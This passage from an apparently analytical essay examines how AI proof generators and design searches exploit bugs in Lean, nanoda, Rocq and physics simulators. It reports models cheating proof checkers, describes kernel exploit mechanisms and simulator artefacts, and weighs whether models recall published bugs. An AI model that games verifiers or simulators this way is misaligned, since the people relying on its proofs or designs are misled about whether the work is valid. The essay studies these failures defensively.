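Under the old checker, the cheating model would have scored twice as many solved problems as the retrained model did under the new check. The retrained model was better at producing valid proofs, but it hadn't stopped cheating altogether. Of its 702 proofs that met the old requirements, 203 (29%) failed the new check, though some of these may have been honest if the new check is too strict.

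Like DeepSeek's case, this one doesn't establish where the tricks came from. All nine patterns use documented features of Lean, and Xu had publicly listed redefining symbols as a possible exploit in May 2025, ten months before the LongCat paper. The model's training data could therefore have described at least one of the patterns, though it didn't necessarily. The team doesn't report how often the model used each pattern before reinforcement learning began, which would have helped to show whether the pattern was already present or resulted from the rewards.

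## The Collatz "disproof" that passed two Lean checkers

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. The conjecture was still open in July 2026, and extensive testing had not found a counterexample.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written in Lean with help from an AI model. It contained no "sorry". Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. But the proof was invalid and relied on a bug in each program. DeepSeek's faulty "apply?" proofs had never reached the kernel, but this time the kernel itself accepted an invalid proof, which makes its bug a soundness bug in the strict sense.

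### A deliberate demonstration

According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's files to a short proof of "False" and reported the bug on 28 July. In Lean, "False" is a statement that has no valid proof and implies every other statement. The Lean team posted a fix one hour after the report and released it the same day in version 4.32.2.

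Anyone who can prove False can prove the Collatz conjecture as easily as disprove it, so the exploit had nothing to do with the mathematics. The conjecture was a good choice for a demonstration because its statement is short enough for readers to check themselves. The Lean version in Google DeepMind's *Collatz conjecture* consists of a definition of the step and one line for the claim that, from any positive number, some number of steps leads to 1. By contrast, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of supporting code, any of which could contain a mistake.

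Kumar evidently knew the disproof was fake when he published it. In the LessWrong post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, two formal verification specialists, Max and Thomas, bet on whether a subtler fake will appear. Max writes that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" to launch his company, which uses Candle, a formally verified proof checker that Kumar co-wrote. Lean's release note (2026) for version 4.32.2 also credits Kumar with discovering the bug and demonstrating its combination with nanoda's bug.

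A person therefore chose to publish a false proof, and the case doesn't show how often a model would attack a kernel without being asked. De Moura reports that Kumar had AI assistance but doesn't name the model or explain which parts of the exploit it contributed.

### An unchecked position and an unverified name

Every expression in Lean has a type, such as "whole number" or "proof that 2 + 2 = 4". The kernel verifies a proof by checking that all its parts have the right types. An expression is ill-typed if its parts have the wrong types, such as one that adds 3 to a list.

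Lean users define an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This type is nested because trees occur inside another type, the list. To process a nested type, the kernel generates a helper type, which here is in effect a version of "list" that holds only trees.

"List" has a parameter, the type of the list's items. A type can also have a phantom parameter, which appears in the type's name but isn't used to build its members. The kernel dropped phantom parameters when it generated the helper type, so it never type-checked the expressions supplied for them. An attacker could supply an ill-typed expression and get the kernel to accept a proof of False.

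nanoda did check that position. Its own bug concerned projections, which are expressions that extract one component of an object, such as the first coordinate of a point. A projection includes the name of the object's type, and nanoda did not verify the name. Kumar's proof took advantage of both bugs by putting an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the position that Lean's kernel skipped.

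Ordinary Lean code can't trigger the kernel bug, because the software that processes source files checks the phantom parameters and reports an error. The exploit uses a metaprogram to send the type definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprograms, which de Moura calls misguided. An attacker could also write a compiled file directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions without relying on other software. Comparator didn't stop the exploit, because the malformed definition remains in the export and reaches the same kernel.

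### Had the model read the nanoda report?

Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and the fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report and about four days before Kumar published his proof. De Moura writes that Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean's kernel, suggested that the two discoveries came close together because models strong enough to find such a bug had become available.

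Pure accident is a poor explanation for the proof itself, since the expression in the skipped position was one that nanoda happened to accept. The remaining possibilities lead to different predictions:

| How the model could have learned of the nanoda bug | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Recalled it from training data | The model can describe the bug without internet access, but a similar model with an earlier training cut-off can't |
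| Looked up the report during the task | The session log shows the lookup, and the exploit becomes much rarer without internet access |
| Found it by studying or testing nanoda | A model with an earlier cut-off and no internet access finds it again when given nanoda's code |

(The training cut-off is the date after which no text entered a model's training data.)

The model is very unlikely to have recalled Chen's report. Developers usually need months to finish a model after its training data cut-off, and this one was available to Kumar in late July, the same month as the report. It could have trained on an older description of the same weakness, but de Moura doesn't mention one.

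A model with web access could easily have found the report during the task. But anyone who followed up on the report would have learned that the current version of nanoda no longer had the bug, and someone trying to discredit the recommended checkers would presumably have preferred a bug that still worked. This is only slight evidence against the model having found the report during the task, because it might have read the report before the fix came out, or Kumar might not have cared.

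The dates give some support to Breitner's suggestion. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Three bugs in Lean's checkers came to light within about a week, before the Collatz proof had drawn attention to the subject. We would expect this if new models had made such bugs easier to find. The evidence would be stronger if Chen had also used AI, but de Moura doesn't say whether that was the case. Breitner's explanation is also compatible with Kumar's. If strong models were finding bugs in many places, two people could easily have found the same one in the same week without any contact.

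The answer matters more for the generator's independence than for the checkers' reliability, since the proof would be false either way. If the model looked up Chen's report during the task, it would still count as independent, because the reference model could have looked it up too.

It is even harder to argue that the model recalled a specific report of the bug in Lean's own kernel, because Kumar is credited with discovering it. The model could still have learned from public text where to look. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean project, which aims to prove mathematically that a Lean kernel is correct, had not yet covered inductive types. Related features have also caused problems elsewhere, including several soundness bugs in the proof assistant Rocq. A model that had read about these difficulties might start its search with nested types without knowing of any particular flaw in them.

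### The arithmetic of two checkers

People run a second checker because they expect it to catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 bad proofs and that their errors are unrelated. The chance that both accept a given bad proof is then

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

If A means that the first checker accepts a bad proof and B that the second does, the general rule is

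P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The simple multiplication works only if P(B given A) equals P(B), so that a failure of the first checker makes a failure of the second no more likely. A generator that knows about the flaws can break this condition even if the two programs have no code in common. In the table, the generator uses whatever it knows in every proposal:

| Invented example | First checker accepts | Second accepts, given that the first did | Both accept |
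|---|---|---|---|
| Knows neither flaw | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Knows the first checker's flaw | Always | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Knows both flaws and can combine them | Always | Always | Always |

Each checker here provides about 10 bits of protection, which are lost if the generator has learned that checker's flaw. Even if a generator that has learned both flaws targets them in only 1% of its proposals and succeeds half the time, both checkers wrongly accept 0.5% of what it submits. That is 5,000 times the original rate, a loss of about 12 bits of protection. Over 100 proposals, the chance of at least one false accept rises from 0.01% to 39%.

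The last row of the table requires a single proof that triggers both flaws. For two bugs chosen at random, such a proof might not exist. Lean's kernel bug made one easy to find because the kernel ignored the expression in the phantom position, so an attacker could choose that expression for its effect on the other checker. According to the Lean release note, the bug can therefore be combined with unrelated bugs in an external checker. For anyone who knew about the kernel bug, the two checkers together offered no more protection than nanoda alone.

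The figure of 1 in 1,000 is also an average over all bad proofs, so it is a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed. An honest mistake in a Lean proof would almost never involve a metaprogram that sends a malformed type to the kernel. Both checkers could therefore catch every bad proof in a test on millions of honest failures, and the test would still miss the Collatz exploit.

Checkers can also share errors for reasons unrelated to the generator. Adding a third checker with unrelated errors would lower the invented rate to one in a billion. But lean4lean would not have provided this protection, because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's and had the same bug. For this bug, P(B given A) was close to 1 for those two programs, regardless of the generator's training data.

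### Whether the second checker had worked

In a June 2026 presentation, the Lean team argued that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. On 30 July, Lawrence Paulson (2026), who created the proof assistant Isabelle, used the Collatz case to question this in *Why is it all in the kernel?* He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Independent checking also requires the proof assistant to keep a complete record of each proof, which takes up a lot of memory. He compared this to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find after a breakdown that the spare doesn't start either.

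Paulson also thinks the systems that keep such records are more prone to soundness bugs, because they build complicated features like nested inductive types into the kernel. Isabelle instead derives these features from a few basic rules, which is laborious but leaves less in the kernel to go wrong. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

Two days later, De Moura argued the opposite. He said that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the exploit needed a different bug in each of two implementations. The latest version of nanoda on the day Kumar published his proof would have rejected it. Had Kumar used that version, Paulson would have had the example he was missing. De Moura added that nanoda caught all the other kernel bugs that an AI system at OpenAI had just found, although these came from a search for bugs and not from a false theorem that somebody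 had put forward.

Needing two bugs makes an attack harder for someone who has to discover both, but less so for a generator that can read about one of them. A single mistake can also defeat both checkers if the developers of each made it. On 21 August, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug in the test for whether an expression is a proposition, and nanoda had also accepted the bogus proof. The Lean team believed that lean4lean did not have this bug. So the useful second checker was nanoda (once updated) in the Collatz case and lean4lean in the August case, and nobody could have known in advance which to pick.

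Reviewers offer another check. Max says anyone who examined the Collatz proof could tell it was a cheat, and so could Claude. Thomas points out that if the malformed type is written as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the kernel is involved. A reviewer could automate this test for every definition in a proof. Max expects a future fake to be subtler. He has bet $256 that within a year, experienced Lean programmers will need at least 48 hours of scrutiny to find the flaw in an AI-generated proof that passes Comparator. Thomas bet against it, mainly because Lean gives reviewers so many ways to inspect a proof, but he worries about small exploits hidden in enormous files.

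By November, the soundness bug had become an argument in a wider debate. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers the month before, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena rejects two simple reactions people might have: treating everything with Lean code as certainly correct, or saying that Lean checking means little because of the bug and because AI systems tend to reward hack. It recommends a series of tests for AI-generated code, many of which nobody had yet run on OpenAI's papers.

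### Old versions and newer models

Whether the Collatz proof passed depended on which versions of the two checkers a person had installed:

| Lean's kernel | nanoda | Result for the Collatz proof |
|---|---|---|
| Without the fix | Without the fix | Both accept |
| Without the fix | With the fix | nanoda rejects |
| With the fix | Without the fix | Lean's kernel rejects |
| With the fix | With the fix | Both reject |

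One up-to-date checker is enough to stop this particular proof. But in the days before 28 July, no fix for Lean's kernel existed, so only a copy of nanoda updated within the past week could stop it, and few people update a checker that often. The Lean team advised users who might receive malicious proofs to update both programs. Its public Comparator website now runs nanoda by default and follows nanoda's updates daily.

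Publishing a fix protects people who install it but raises the risk for everyone else, because the report and the changed code show where the old version is weak. This is a particular problem in AI training because developers often stay on one version of Lean for a long time. DeepSeek trained its prover with Lean 4.9, and within days of the model's release users were already discussing a bug in Lean 4.19.

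Recall was an unlikely explanation in July 2026 because the nanoda report was so new, but it will be much more plausible for later models. Their training data may include Gopinathan's report, de Moura's account of both bugs, and the exploit-based tests that the Lean team added to a public collection. If a developer trains such a model against versions of Lean and nanoda from early July 2026, the model could have learned about both flaws before its first attempt, as in the last row of the invented example.

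Since version 4.35.0, Lean has come with four additional kernels, including nanoda and lean4lean. A single command now rechecks a project with all of them (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Distributing the kernels together should make people less likely to update Lean and forget nanoda. It doesn't help a project that stays on an old release, because the bundled kernels will be just as old.

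## AI searches for kernel bugs in Rocq and Lean

In March 2026, four months before the Collatz proof, the researcher Tristan Stérin asked Claude Opus 4.6 to break proof checkers by deriving False. He gave it lists of past soundness bugs and tips from experts. Over about 72 hours, the model found seven ways to derive False in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. Among Lean's checkers, it found two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in the official kernel.

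The search reused the set-up of an experiment from the month before. Stérin (2026) reported in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* that the model had proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in a Rocq proof about the longest-running small Turing machines, with no human input beyond the prompt.

The seven-to-none result isn't a fair comparison of the soundness of Rocq's and Lean's kernels, because the tips for Rocq were more precise. Lean's kernel also contained bugs at the time. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) lists every Lean 4 version up to 4.31.0 as vulnerable to the bug that Kumar later used, so Opus 4.6 missed at least one.

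*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains that a single exploit proves a kernel unsound, but no finite number of failed attacks can prove it sound, because soundness requires the kernel to reject every possible invalid proof. A failed search does make an easy exploit less likely, by an amount that depends on the searcher. By July, people working with newer models were finding bugs in the official kernel.

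Stérin's experiment also can't show how much the lists of old bugs helped, because every run had them. Measuring that would take runs with the same model, tips and hours but no list. Even that comparison might understate the value of documented bugs, since many of the same reports were probably in Opus 4.6's training data and the model might recall them without the list.

### What a model can learn from a fixed bug

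Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs. The edition in the Coq 8.20 documentation, *critical-bugs.md*, describes about 50 fixed bugs and six open ones. Most entries name the faulty component, the affected versions and the person who found the bug, and many point to a working exploit.

An attacker can learn from such a list where to look. Five of the fixed bugs involve the guard checker, the part of the kernel that ensures that recursive definitions terminate. It normally lets a function call itself only on a smaller piece of its input. Without that rule, someone could define a number equal to its own successor and prove False almost immediately. Coq's developers fixed one guard-checker bug in 2008 and another in 2014.

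People were still finding bugs in the guard checker in 2026, so "look in the guard checker" remained good advice after the bug of 2008 was repaired. *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint*, by the security company VulnCheck, describes a bug it credits to Stérin and Brossard. A recursive function passes itself to a second recursive function, which then calls it on a value that isn't smaller. The guard checker catches this when the second function is a plain definition, but it didn't follow calls through another recursive function. VulnCheck's *Guard Checker Accepts Non Terminating Fixpoint via Unchecked Cross Calls* credits Stérin with another bug, which had entered the code only with version 8.20. Rocq 9.2.0 fixed both bugs, which were probably among Stérin's seven. For a third, VulnCheck's *Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree after Transport* reports a proposed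 fix that the developers had not yet merged.

The list also shows which mistakes programmers tend to repeat. Coq's kernel refers to variables by number, counting outwards from where the variable appears, and has to adjust the numbers whenever it moves an expression. At least four entries come from mistakes in this numbering, in different parts of the kernel.

Part of an old exploit can also be reused. An attacker has to make the kernel check an expression incorrectly, then turn that error into a proof of False. The second and third guard-checker bugs of 2026 have different causes, but both exploits end with a number that equals its own successor. Someone who already knows how to do this second step only has to find a new way to cause the error.

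A model that has read about past bugs in the guard checker and then finds a new one there has relied partly on recall and partly on discovery. Searching its output for known exploits would not detect the influence of what it had read.

Accidental exploitation also seems more plausible in Rocq than in Lean. VulnCheck describes the first bug as exploitable with ordinary definitions, without plugins or unsafe settings, so a generator might conceivably trigger it unintentionally while writing a faulty recursive function. The Coq list describes accidental exploitation as very unlikely for the 2008 bug but possible for one universe bug. Lean's recent kernel bugs all require deliberately constructed input.

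### The bugs in Lean's kernel

The bug that Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol, which Lean 4.32.1 fixed on 22 July, came from a missing check. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-72711 Detail*, the kernel checked definitions and theorems for free variables, which are symbols that stand for something nobody has supplied, but not "opaque" declarations, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. A metaprogram could get the kernel to create a temporary variable standing for a proof of False, wait until the kernel had discarded it, and then submit it as the contents of an opaque declaration. The variable's type was still in the kernel's cache, and VulnCheck's *Kernel Accepts Opaque Declaration with an Unbound Free Variable* reports that the kernel read the cache before the test that would have failed.

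This exploit works only if the metaprogram runs in the same process as the kernel. Lean's developers point out that a malicious metaprogram running there already has more direct ways to cheat, and that the bug doesn't affect Comparator.

The Collatz bug came a week later and prompted a wider search. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers look for more mistakes using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, and de Moura lists six resulting fixes. Version 4.33.0 was released on 10 August, and its notes (Lean, 2026) class three of the six as soundness bugs and a fourth as a possible one. Only one of them could get a false proof past Comparator running without a second kernel. Another involved nested inductive types, as the Collatz bug had. The release also made Lean's kernel compare the type names in projections, which nanoda had failed to check.

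Selsam then reported three more ways to prove False, which OpenAI's internal models had helped find. Lean's developers blocked them in version 4.33.1 on 21 August and added further safeguards in 4.34.0 on 14 September.

The first bug concerned how the kernel checks whether two expressions are equal by definition, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. The check sometimes misses a real equality, so it can confirm that A equals B and that B equals C but fail to confirm that A equals C. The kernel stored expressions it had found equal in groups, and once A, B and C were in one group, it could also confirm that A equals C. Its result therefore depended on what it had already compared. An attacker could make the kernel get one result while computing the type of a rule for handling a new kind of data, and the other while computing what the rule did. One part of the rule then required four arguments and another supplied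 three, which led to a proof of False. An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits from the bug.

The second was the faulty test for propositions, which nanoda shared. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as identical, so its kernel has to prevent anyone from extracting data from a proof, because two proofs it treats as identical could contain different data. When the kernel couldn't determine whether an expression was a proposition, it treated it as not being one instead of rejecting it. The ban on extraction then didn't apply, and an attacker could take "true" from one proof and "false" from another that the kernel considered the same. The first fix was incomplete because, according to Lean's notes, a second file contained its own copy of the old code, next to a comment saying that it should use the shared test.

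The third bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while a Lean program runs, and not in Lean's logic. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so it wrapped around after about 4.3 billion references. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could get the kernel to keep using an object that the runtime had already freed, and use this to prove False.

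The opaque-declaration bug and the Collatz bug both came from a check that the kernel applied in most places but omitted in one. The opaque-declaration bug also relied on a cache, as did the equality bug a month later. A model that had read the July report would have had good reason to inspect the kernel's other caches. Nobody has said whether OpenAI's models used the report this way, and a careful search of the code could also have led them to those caches.

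Attackers can also target code outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in Lean's string-slicing function, found while using GPT-5.6, that makes a nonsensical proof appear correct. De Moura had expected further kernel exploits after the Collatz proof. "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels," he wrote in a comment that Brossard quotes.

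### Do several kernels make a shared exploit unlikely?

De Moura's answer to these bugs is to check each proof with several independent kernels. Someone writing a kernel from scratch has no particular reason to repeat a programming mistake from another, so each added kernel should make a shared exploit less likely. In June, Lean's developers listed the official C++ kernel alongside nanoda and nanobruijn, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean.

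The memory bug supports the argument well, because kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were immune. Bugs in older versions of GMP, the arithmetic library that the official kernel used for large numbers, also support it. They could lead Lean to wrong results in rare cases, but a kernel with its own arithmetic would catch those errors.

An older example comes from Rocq, which has a second checker, coqchk, that rechecks compiled files. According to the Coq list, Tassi discovered a bug by running coqchk on a large mathematical library, after Coq had failed to save some universe constraints. This seems to be the kind of case Paulson said he didn't know of, where another checker exposed a soundness error that the main system had missed. But coqchk isn't fully independent, and the same list includes bugs that affected both programs.

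For Lean, four of the recent bugs allow a comparison of the two best-known alternatives:

| Bug in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameters (Collatz) | Did not have this bug | Had the same bug |
| Equality cache | Rejects both exploits | Rejects both exploits |
| Test for propositions | Accepted the false proof | Believed to be unaffected |
| Overflowing reference counter | Unaffected | Uses the same runtime |

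Neither alternative protects against all four bugs, but for each bug at least one of them does. This supports running both more than it supports choosing one carefully.

It also shows how far real kernels are from the simple multiplication of error rates. Nanoda's behaviour is known for seven soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed between 28 July and 21 August, and it shared one of them. If those seven were typical, an attacker who learned of a random bug in the official kernel would have about a one-in-seven chance that it also worked on nanoda. Nanoda would then add

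log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits

of protection, compared with the 10 bits that the second checker provided in the invented example. Seven bugs are far too few for a precise figure, and the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 50%. Nor would a generator that had read the August release notes choose at random, because it would know which of the seven worked on both.

The shared bug in the test for propositions is the most awkward case for de Moura's argument, because Bailey wrote nanoda separately and in a different language. Developers who implement the same rules separately can still make the same mistake, because a detail that is easy to overlook in one kernel is probably easy to overlook in the other.

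Lean4lean's ported code helps explain its failure in the Collatz case. Developers could avoid such failures by writing each kernel from scratch, but porting is quicker and makes it easier to match the official kernel's behaviour.

Copying also means that the number of available kernels overstates how many are independent. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs many kernels on the same tests, includes several built from existing ones. For example, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental variant of nanoda that skips some comparisons to save time. Checking a proof with both kernels gives little protection against a mistake in the code they share.

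Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, its version of the first equality exploit, shows nanoda, nanobruijn and lean4lean rejecting the false proof, while two lesser-known kernels, rpylean and nyaya, accept it. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* shows rpylean and nyaya rejecting the second exploit of the same bug. Whether two kernels fail together can therefore depend on the exploit as well as the bug, and a kernel that rejects one published exploit may still accept another.

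### A bet on 48 hours of scrutiny

If a false proof got past every kernel, people could still notice it. In September 2026, Max and Thomas bet on whether people would do so within 48 hours. Max can win only if at least two experienced Lean programmers have discussed the proof publicly. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the theorem's statement.

Max expects commercial incentives to lead AI companies to train heavily on mathematical proof, an unusually attractive subject for reinforcement learning because software can check the answers. Such training regularly produces models that cheat. A model that had learned to get past both Lean's kernel and the company's monitoring would probably be good at fooling human reviewers too. Max also draws on his experience in computer security, where attackers have exploited even the physics of memory chips. The reference-counter bug makes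 that worry less far-fetched for Lean, because it needed 18 gigabytes of memory but no mistake in the logic.

He adds that OpenAI may have found some of the bugs it reported because a model exploited them during training. The available accounts suggest otherwise. De Moura describes a search with a cybersecurity system, and the notes for Lean version 4.34.0 attribute the later three bugs to adversarial testing (Lean, 2026). Neither account covers how OpenAI first noticed each bug.

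Thomas agrees with much of this. He expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, and is betting only that Lean programmers would find the flaw quickly. To interfere with Lean's normal processing, an exploit has to use distinctive commands that are hard to disguise. If the bug is in the kernel, the false proof also has to work as exported data, which reviewers can load into a clean copy of Lean and examine without running any of the attacker's code. An exploit that gets past the kernel may still fail when a reviewer displays the proof in another form.

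The equality exploits fit his description of hacks as brittle. They depended on a numerical coincidence between the short codes the kernel uses to compare expressions quickly. Whoever built them had to choose constants that made the codes match at one stage and differ at another, and the affected kernels rejected the first exploit as soon as one match disappeared. A reviewer who changed almost anything nearby would have seen the proof fail.

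The Collatz proof is an uncertain precedent. Gopinathan reported the kernel bug three days after the proof was published, which is longer than the bet requires. However, recognising that a proof is invalid is easier than identifying the bug it exploits, and this proof was poorly disguised.

Thomas's defence is weaker against mistakes in the theorem's statement, which he admits his analysis barely covers. The kernel, the exported data and the proof can all be correct even when the statement is wrong. Reviewers have to notice that one of perhaps thousands of lines of definitions doesn't mean what a mathematician would expect, and displaying Lean's internal workings won't help them find it. Max seems more likely to win this way, and the model wouldn't need to know about any kernel bug.

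## Simulators whose bugs are publicly documented

Engineers use simulators to estimate how a robot, a bridge or a solar panel would behave before anyone builds it. When an AI system proposes the designs, the simulator is the checker. Unlike a proof kernel, which should never accept a false proof, a simulator is inexact on purpose, because an exact calculation would take too long or is impossible. A false accept is a design that scores well in the simulator but would not perform well in reality. Such a design usually depends on a simulator artefact, meaning behaviour that is possible in the simulator but not in the real system.

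### How artefacts arise

Most physics simulators move time forward in small jumps. Suppose a ball flies at 50 metres per second towards a wall 10 centimetres thick, and the simulator updates positions every hundredth of a second. The ball moves 50 centimetres per step, so it can be in front of the wall at one step and behind it at the next. A simulator that checks for overlap only at each step will then miss the collision. For a very small ball with a random starting position, the chance of passing through the wall is

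1 − (wall thickness ÷ distance per step) = 1 − 10/50 = 80%.

At 10.5 metres per second, the ball has only about a 5% chance of getting through. But a designer who knows the time step can exploit this by choosing a starting position from which the ball gets through every time. Game developers call this effect tunnelling, and physics engine manuals include warnings about it.

Time steps can also create energy. The simplest way to calculate motion, Euler's method, assumes that speed and force stay constant during each step. For a mass bouncing on a spring, with natural frequency ω (in radians per second) and time step Δt, every step multiplies the total energy by

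1 + ω²Δt².

With ω = 10 and Δt = 0.01 seconds, the energy grows by 1% per step and reaches 2.7 times its starting value after one simulated second. A real spring would gain no energy. Doubling the frequency quadruples the gain per step, so rapid vibrations gain the most energy.

Contact forces are another source of artefacts. Many simulators let two objects overlap slightly and then push them apart with a stiff artificial spring. If the overlap becomes too deep, the spring can add energy and launch an object. In a simulation of airflow, a coarse grid can't represent a gap narrower than one cell. A simulator may also omit a constraint altogether. A program that traces sunlight doesn't model gravity, so a panel can hang in mid-air.

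### Exploits found by blind search

People learned about these artefacts partly from programs that had not been trained on any text. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures by randomly varying their bodies and nervous systems and keeping the best performers. Some evolved to swim at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts, because errors in Euler's method gave them free energy. Joel Lehman and colleagues retold this case in a 2018 collection of anecdotes about digital evolution, which also describes a program evolved to brake landing aircraft. The program got a perfect score by applying a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero.

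Also in 2018, Patryk Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained neural networks to play Atari games by a similar process of random variation and selection. In Q*bert, one network finished the first level and then hopped around in a seemingly random way. The game didn't move on to the next level. Instead the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million points. (A glitch in a game is not strictly a simulator artefact, since the game isn't imitating anything, but it lets an agent score highly without playing as intended.)

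All of these accounts are now available as training text, along with the bug trackers of open-source physics engines and players' catalogues of glitches. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides a similar list for professional tools, covering documented simplifications in ten simulators of computer systems. One network model leaves out congestion, for example, so a design that floods the network with traffic would look faster than it is. Developers choose simplifications like this to save computing time and have little reason to remove them. A generator that knows about one may therefore be able to exploit it for years, whereas it can no longer exploit a bug in Lean's kernel once the user installs the fix.

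### Floating solar panels

In a detailed recent case from Google, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) looked for arrangements of solar panels that collect more energy than a flat panel on the same patch of roof (*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*). When the sun is low, a flat panel catches little light, but upright or folded panels can face the sun. A 2012 study had already shown this with calculations and experiments, and the researchers had put their simulator's code on GitHub.

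Google's coding agent, Antigravity, found that code, reproduced the earlier results and corrected several small errors in the optics. A language model then wrote short programs that each generated a structure made of triangular panels. The simulator followed the sun over Boston on 21 June in six-minute steps. At each step, it traced a ray from the centre of each small piece of panel towards the sun to check whether another panel blocked it, and it added up the energy collected over the day. A tree search chose which programs to develop further, and the model was given each program's results before it proposed a change.

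The first search found designs about four times as good as the flat panel, but some of their panels floated unsupported near the top of the permitted space, which let light pass underneath. Antigravity identified the problem and proposed a connectivity test. The test starts from the panels that touch the ground, moves to every panel that shares a corner with one already reached, and penalises the design if any panel remains unreached.

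The next search produced slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels. The simulator registered no shadows across the tiny gaps between panels, so several panels could collect the same light. Brenner and colleagues attribute this to the limited precision of the obstacle-detection test. Ray tracers often ignore anything extremely close to a ray's starting point, because rounding errors would otherwise make a surface shade itself, and such a rule would explain the result. The search also tested panels outside the permitted box, where they avoided the shadows.

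After each search, Antigravity and a human expert inspected the designs. The agent then changed the simulator or the scoring rules, and the search began again. Besides the connectivity test, the repairs included penalties for overlaps and strict enforcement of the box. With these in place, the scores were much lower:

| Design | Panel area allowed (flat panel = 1) | Energy per day (flat panel = 1) |
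|---|---|---|
| "High table": two walls and a roof | 3 | 1.99 |
| Open cube, designed by people in 2012 | 5 | 2.24 |
| South-facing cavity with a central fin | 5 | 2.30 |
| "Tilted waffle" | 20 | 2.29 |

The best repaired design therefore beat the human one by 2.9%, using the same amount of panel. An error of a few per cent in the simulator could account for this margin. Brenner and colleagues don't report repeating the calculation with shorter time steps, running it in a second simulator or building a model. The connectivity test is also lenient, since a panel attached at a single corner passes.

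The waffle's looser area limit would also have allowed the cavity design, so the best structure under that limit must score at least 2.30, and the search missed it. This mainly shows that 200 candidates were too few to find the best design, although Brenner and colleagues suggest that the waffle may be close to a physical limit because its crowded panels shade one another. A search that misses good designs can also miss exploits, so finding no more of them after the last repair is only moderately reassuring.

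### Did the search need to recall anything?

The floating panels can be explained without recall. The part of the prompt that Brenner and colleagues print specifies triangles inside a box but includes no requirement for supports, so a model could suggest a floating panel without noticing a problem. The panel then scored better. Sims's creatures, which had no language, found their exploits the same way.

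The origin of the slivers is less clear. An engineer wouldn't normally propose panels thinner than a millimetre, and computer graphics textbooks discuss how light leaks through tiny gaps in ray tracing. The simulator's code had also been public for years, so the model may have seen it in training. But a search that keeps whatever scores best would also retain a narrow gap that appeared by chance and then narrow it further. The sequence of programs that led to the slivers might have shown whether the gaps shrank gradually or were tiny from the start, but Brenner and colleagues don't publish it.

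The np bound doesn't apply here because the model saw scores between attempts. With that feedback, even a fully independent generator may end up exploiting the simulator's errors. Any effect of recall would show mainly in the first few proposals.

### Game-playing agents and published glitches

Games offer a better chance of detecting recall from training data, because players have documented the games' bugs in detail. Speedrunners, who compete to finish a game as fast as possible, have spent decades collecting shortcuts and glitches. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly AI agents could complete parts of nine games, including famous ones and obscure open-source ones.

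The human record in Mario Kart 64 relies on a shortcut that skips most of the track. None of the models used it, but this is only weak evidence that they didn't recall it. No model had managed to finish the course from scratch, so every run started from an editable recording of a slower drive. Starting from such recordings held the models back in other games. In the open-source game SuperTux, models that began with a recording of 9,498 frames (single screen updates) stayed within 12% of that length, while most of the same models needed only about 1,900 to 2,400 frames when they planned their own route. Fujinuma and colleagues also don't report asking the models whether they knew about the Mario Kart shortcut, so the models may have known about it but been unable to carry it out.

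In Super Mario Bros., GPT-5.6 Sol received a nearly optimal recording from 2003 and improved it by three frames out of 18,834. Faster runs have since replaced that recording, and players have published better techniques, so a model that could recall and apply those techniques should have gained more. However, the techniques require exact timing, so the model may have known about them without being able to perform them.

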